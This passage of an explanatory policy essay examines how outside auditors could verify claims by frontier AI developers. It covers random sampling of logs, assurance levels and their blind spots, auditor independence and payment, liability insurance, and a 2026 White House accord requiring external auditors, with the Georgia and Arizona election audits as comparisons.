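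Replaying a recorded run still cannot show that the chips did nothing else. Outsiders need evidence about the hardware itself to establish that, so it is hard to separate whether the record is complete from whether the hardware can be trusted.

### Choosing the sample

When the random numbers come from a public source such as drand, outsiders can check the draw. They still have to trust that the organisations behind drand did not collude. Unless several servers have registered the seal, they must also trust that the developer made only one seal.

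An ordinary audit can fail because the developer may influence what the auditor sees. In one type of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors receive samples of training and testing logs and assume the samples are representative.

Suppose a developer ran 200 internal evaluations and misreported ten of them. If an auditor picks 20 at random and repeats them, the sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten. The chance could be zero if the developer chooses which 20 are repeated.

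An auditor who picks the sample privately can be confident in it, but the public has to trust that the auditor did not tell the developer in advance which records would be checked. Drawing the sample publicly removes that doubt, takes almost no extra effort, and does not reveal what is in the records.

### What auditors can find

According to Brundage and colleagues, publishing more information would not be enough to establish trust, because much of the important evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. They want private auditors, both companies and nonprofits, to examine it and publish conclusions that others can use. They argue that this work should not depend on governments alone for skill, staff and speed. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors and security testers under strict contracts.

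Several of these authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit if developers have to hire auditors. Their proposal is still unusually clear about what an audit can miss. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with rough estimates of cost and readiness as of January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | Evidence | What the auditor could miss | When it might be possible |
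|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed runs, any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Undisclosed runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
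| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | Compromised hardware or monitoring, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware tests, surprise inspections, several audit teams | New methods of evasion, unknown weaknesses in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

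The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for leading developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the developer's evaluations and checks that the tested model is the one in use. But auditors at either of the levels recommended for the near term cannot detect an undisclosed training run. They look mainly for mistakes and carelessness, not fraud.

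The assurance levels also have no error rate, so a reader who sees "moderate assurance" can't tell how likely a false claim is to pass. An auditor could calculate an error rate for part of the work, such as the repeated evaluations, if the sample were random and the auditor knew how many misreported evaluations would matter. Nobody can calculate one for an opinion about a company's safety culture.

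Audit results can also go out of date quickly. A developer might connect a model to a new tool or loosen a filter the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when any of these change.

Auditors who are both competent and independent are also hard to find. In the *Scientific American* article "Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?", Krywko warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Many of the people who understand the newest systems have worked for the companies that build them and own shares in those companies. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team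 members hold them if they disclosed it.

One proposal is an "auditor of auditors", similar to the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could set standards, inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials. If auditors record their methods and evidence, another auditor with the same access can repeat the work. A replay of a training step is particularly easy to repeat because it has a definite answer, so a second auditor can discover if the first was careless or dishonest.

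### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

In several American proposals, governments would license private organisations, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire IVOs. Connecticut has already created a pilot programme for up to five IVOs, and developers could use certificates from these IVOs to help defend themselves in court. A California bill that would have given certified developers more protection from lawsuits failed this session.

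AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them. An organisation known for strict audits might lose customers to a more lenient one, so competition could lower the quality of verification, which it is supposed to improve.

Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, answers part of this objection in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It proposes that the government set the required outcomes and license the verifiers, so that the developer, the tester and the body that sets the standard would all be separate. A verifier could not then invent an easy standard, but a developer could still choose the verifier that applies the standard most generously. Preventing that would depend largely on how closely the government watches verifiers and whether it is willing to revoke their licences.

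Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They say an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but that this is not enough because the auditor may still hope to be rehired. They suggest that auditors disclose financial ties, avoid depending on one client for much of their income, and wait before moving between an auditing firm and a company it audits. Firms in other industries often treat 10% or 15% of their annual fees as the limit for one client, which could be difficult here because there are so few leading AI developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

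AI Frontiers favors mandatory liability insurance for developers. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a financial reason to examine the developer carefully, whereas a lenient auditor may lose only some of its reputation.

Insurers need to know how often AI systems cause losses and how large those losses are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers lack this information and are excluding AI from their policies. It suggests a national database of AI incidents and government support for catastrophic losses that private insurers could not cover. It also recommends licensing independent verification organizations, so it treats verification and insurance as complementary. Government support would weaken part of the argument for insurance, though, because insurers would have less of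 their own money at stake in the worst disasters.

Neither independent verification nor insurance would necessarily check what a developer says about its training. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a member of Fathom, compares independent verification to a crash test of the product and says it is "not an audit of whether a lab lived up to its word". Such a test cannot show whether a developer's list of training data is true, though it may be more useful for preventing harm than checking old test scores. An insurer would care about the list only if errors in it made insurance claims more likely.

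Statistical audits could limit the damage a biased auditor can do, because drawing the steps to check at random in public stops the auditor from choosing easy ones, and outsiders can check a zero-knowledge proof themselves. The auditor's independence matters most for tasks these methods do not cover, such as searching for undeclared models or judging whether a safety test was hard enough.

### The auditors due by December 31

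The White House accord that President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 promised outside audits but left most of these questions unsettled. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company agreed to set up internal controls and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls worked. A committee of the company's board would review the auditor's reports.

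Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes an accord on controls meant to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from breaking into computer systems. The accord is voluntary, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open that the commitments could become law later.

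The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that each company will hire an outside auditor by December 31 "to monitor model safety". Minimum standards for the internal controls must be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before the standards exist. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

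The published commitments call for auditors to look at safety controls, but not to confirm what data a company used, replay any training, regrade a test or search for undeclared runs. An auditor might do some of this, but a company could keep its commitments without it.

The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what counts as independence, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and one might hire a firm to check controls that the firm had helped design. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions. Even so, an outside auditor who can see internal documents may find mistakes that nobody could find through an API.

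### Who is persuaded?

Good evidence does not always persuade people. In November 2020, Georgia's risk-limiting audit of the presidential election became a full hand count of about five million ballots because the contest was so close. The count confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state. Donald Trump continued to dispute the result, and national polls over the following year found that most Republicans did not think Biden had won the presidency legitimately.

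This is weak evidence about how audits affect public confidence. The polls were about the whole country, and some people might have trusted the result even less without Georgia's count. But the case shows that a thorough audit with a clear result can leave widespread doubt, particularly when political leaders reject the result.

A review without agreed standards can increase distrust. In 2021, Republicans in the Arizona Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a company with no experience auditing elections, to examine about 2.1 million ballots from Maricopa County. The company's chief executive had already promoted claims of election fraud, and the company changed its procedures during the count. Its hand count gave Biden 99 more votes and Trump 261 fewer than the official result, but its report questioned thousands of ballots on other grounds. County officials rejected these claims, but the report still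 gave people who already doubted the election new reasons to do so.

Cyber Ninjas did not have to say beforehand which discrepancies would matter or what evidence would settle the question. An AI auditor could avoid this problem by publishing the claim being tested, the sampling method, the allowed error and the consequence of a failed check before starting work.

The public would still see much less than election observers do. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving outsiders a standard summary of what the auditor examined, the level of assurance and the conclusions, while the company's board receives the full report. A reader who distrusts the auditor has little reason to believe the summary. At AAL-4, several independently selected teams would do the audit, so critics of a company might trust at least one of them. Even with a zero-knowledge proof, most people would have to rely on an expert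 to interpret it.
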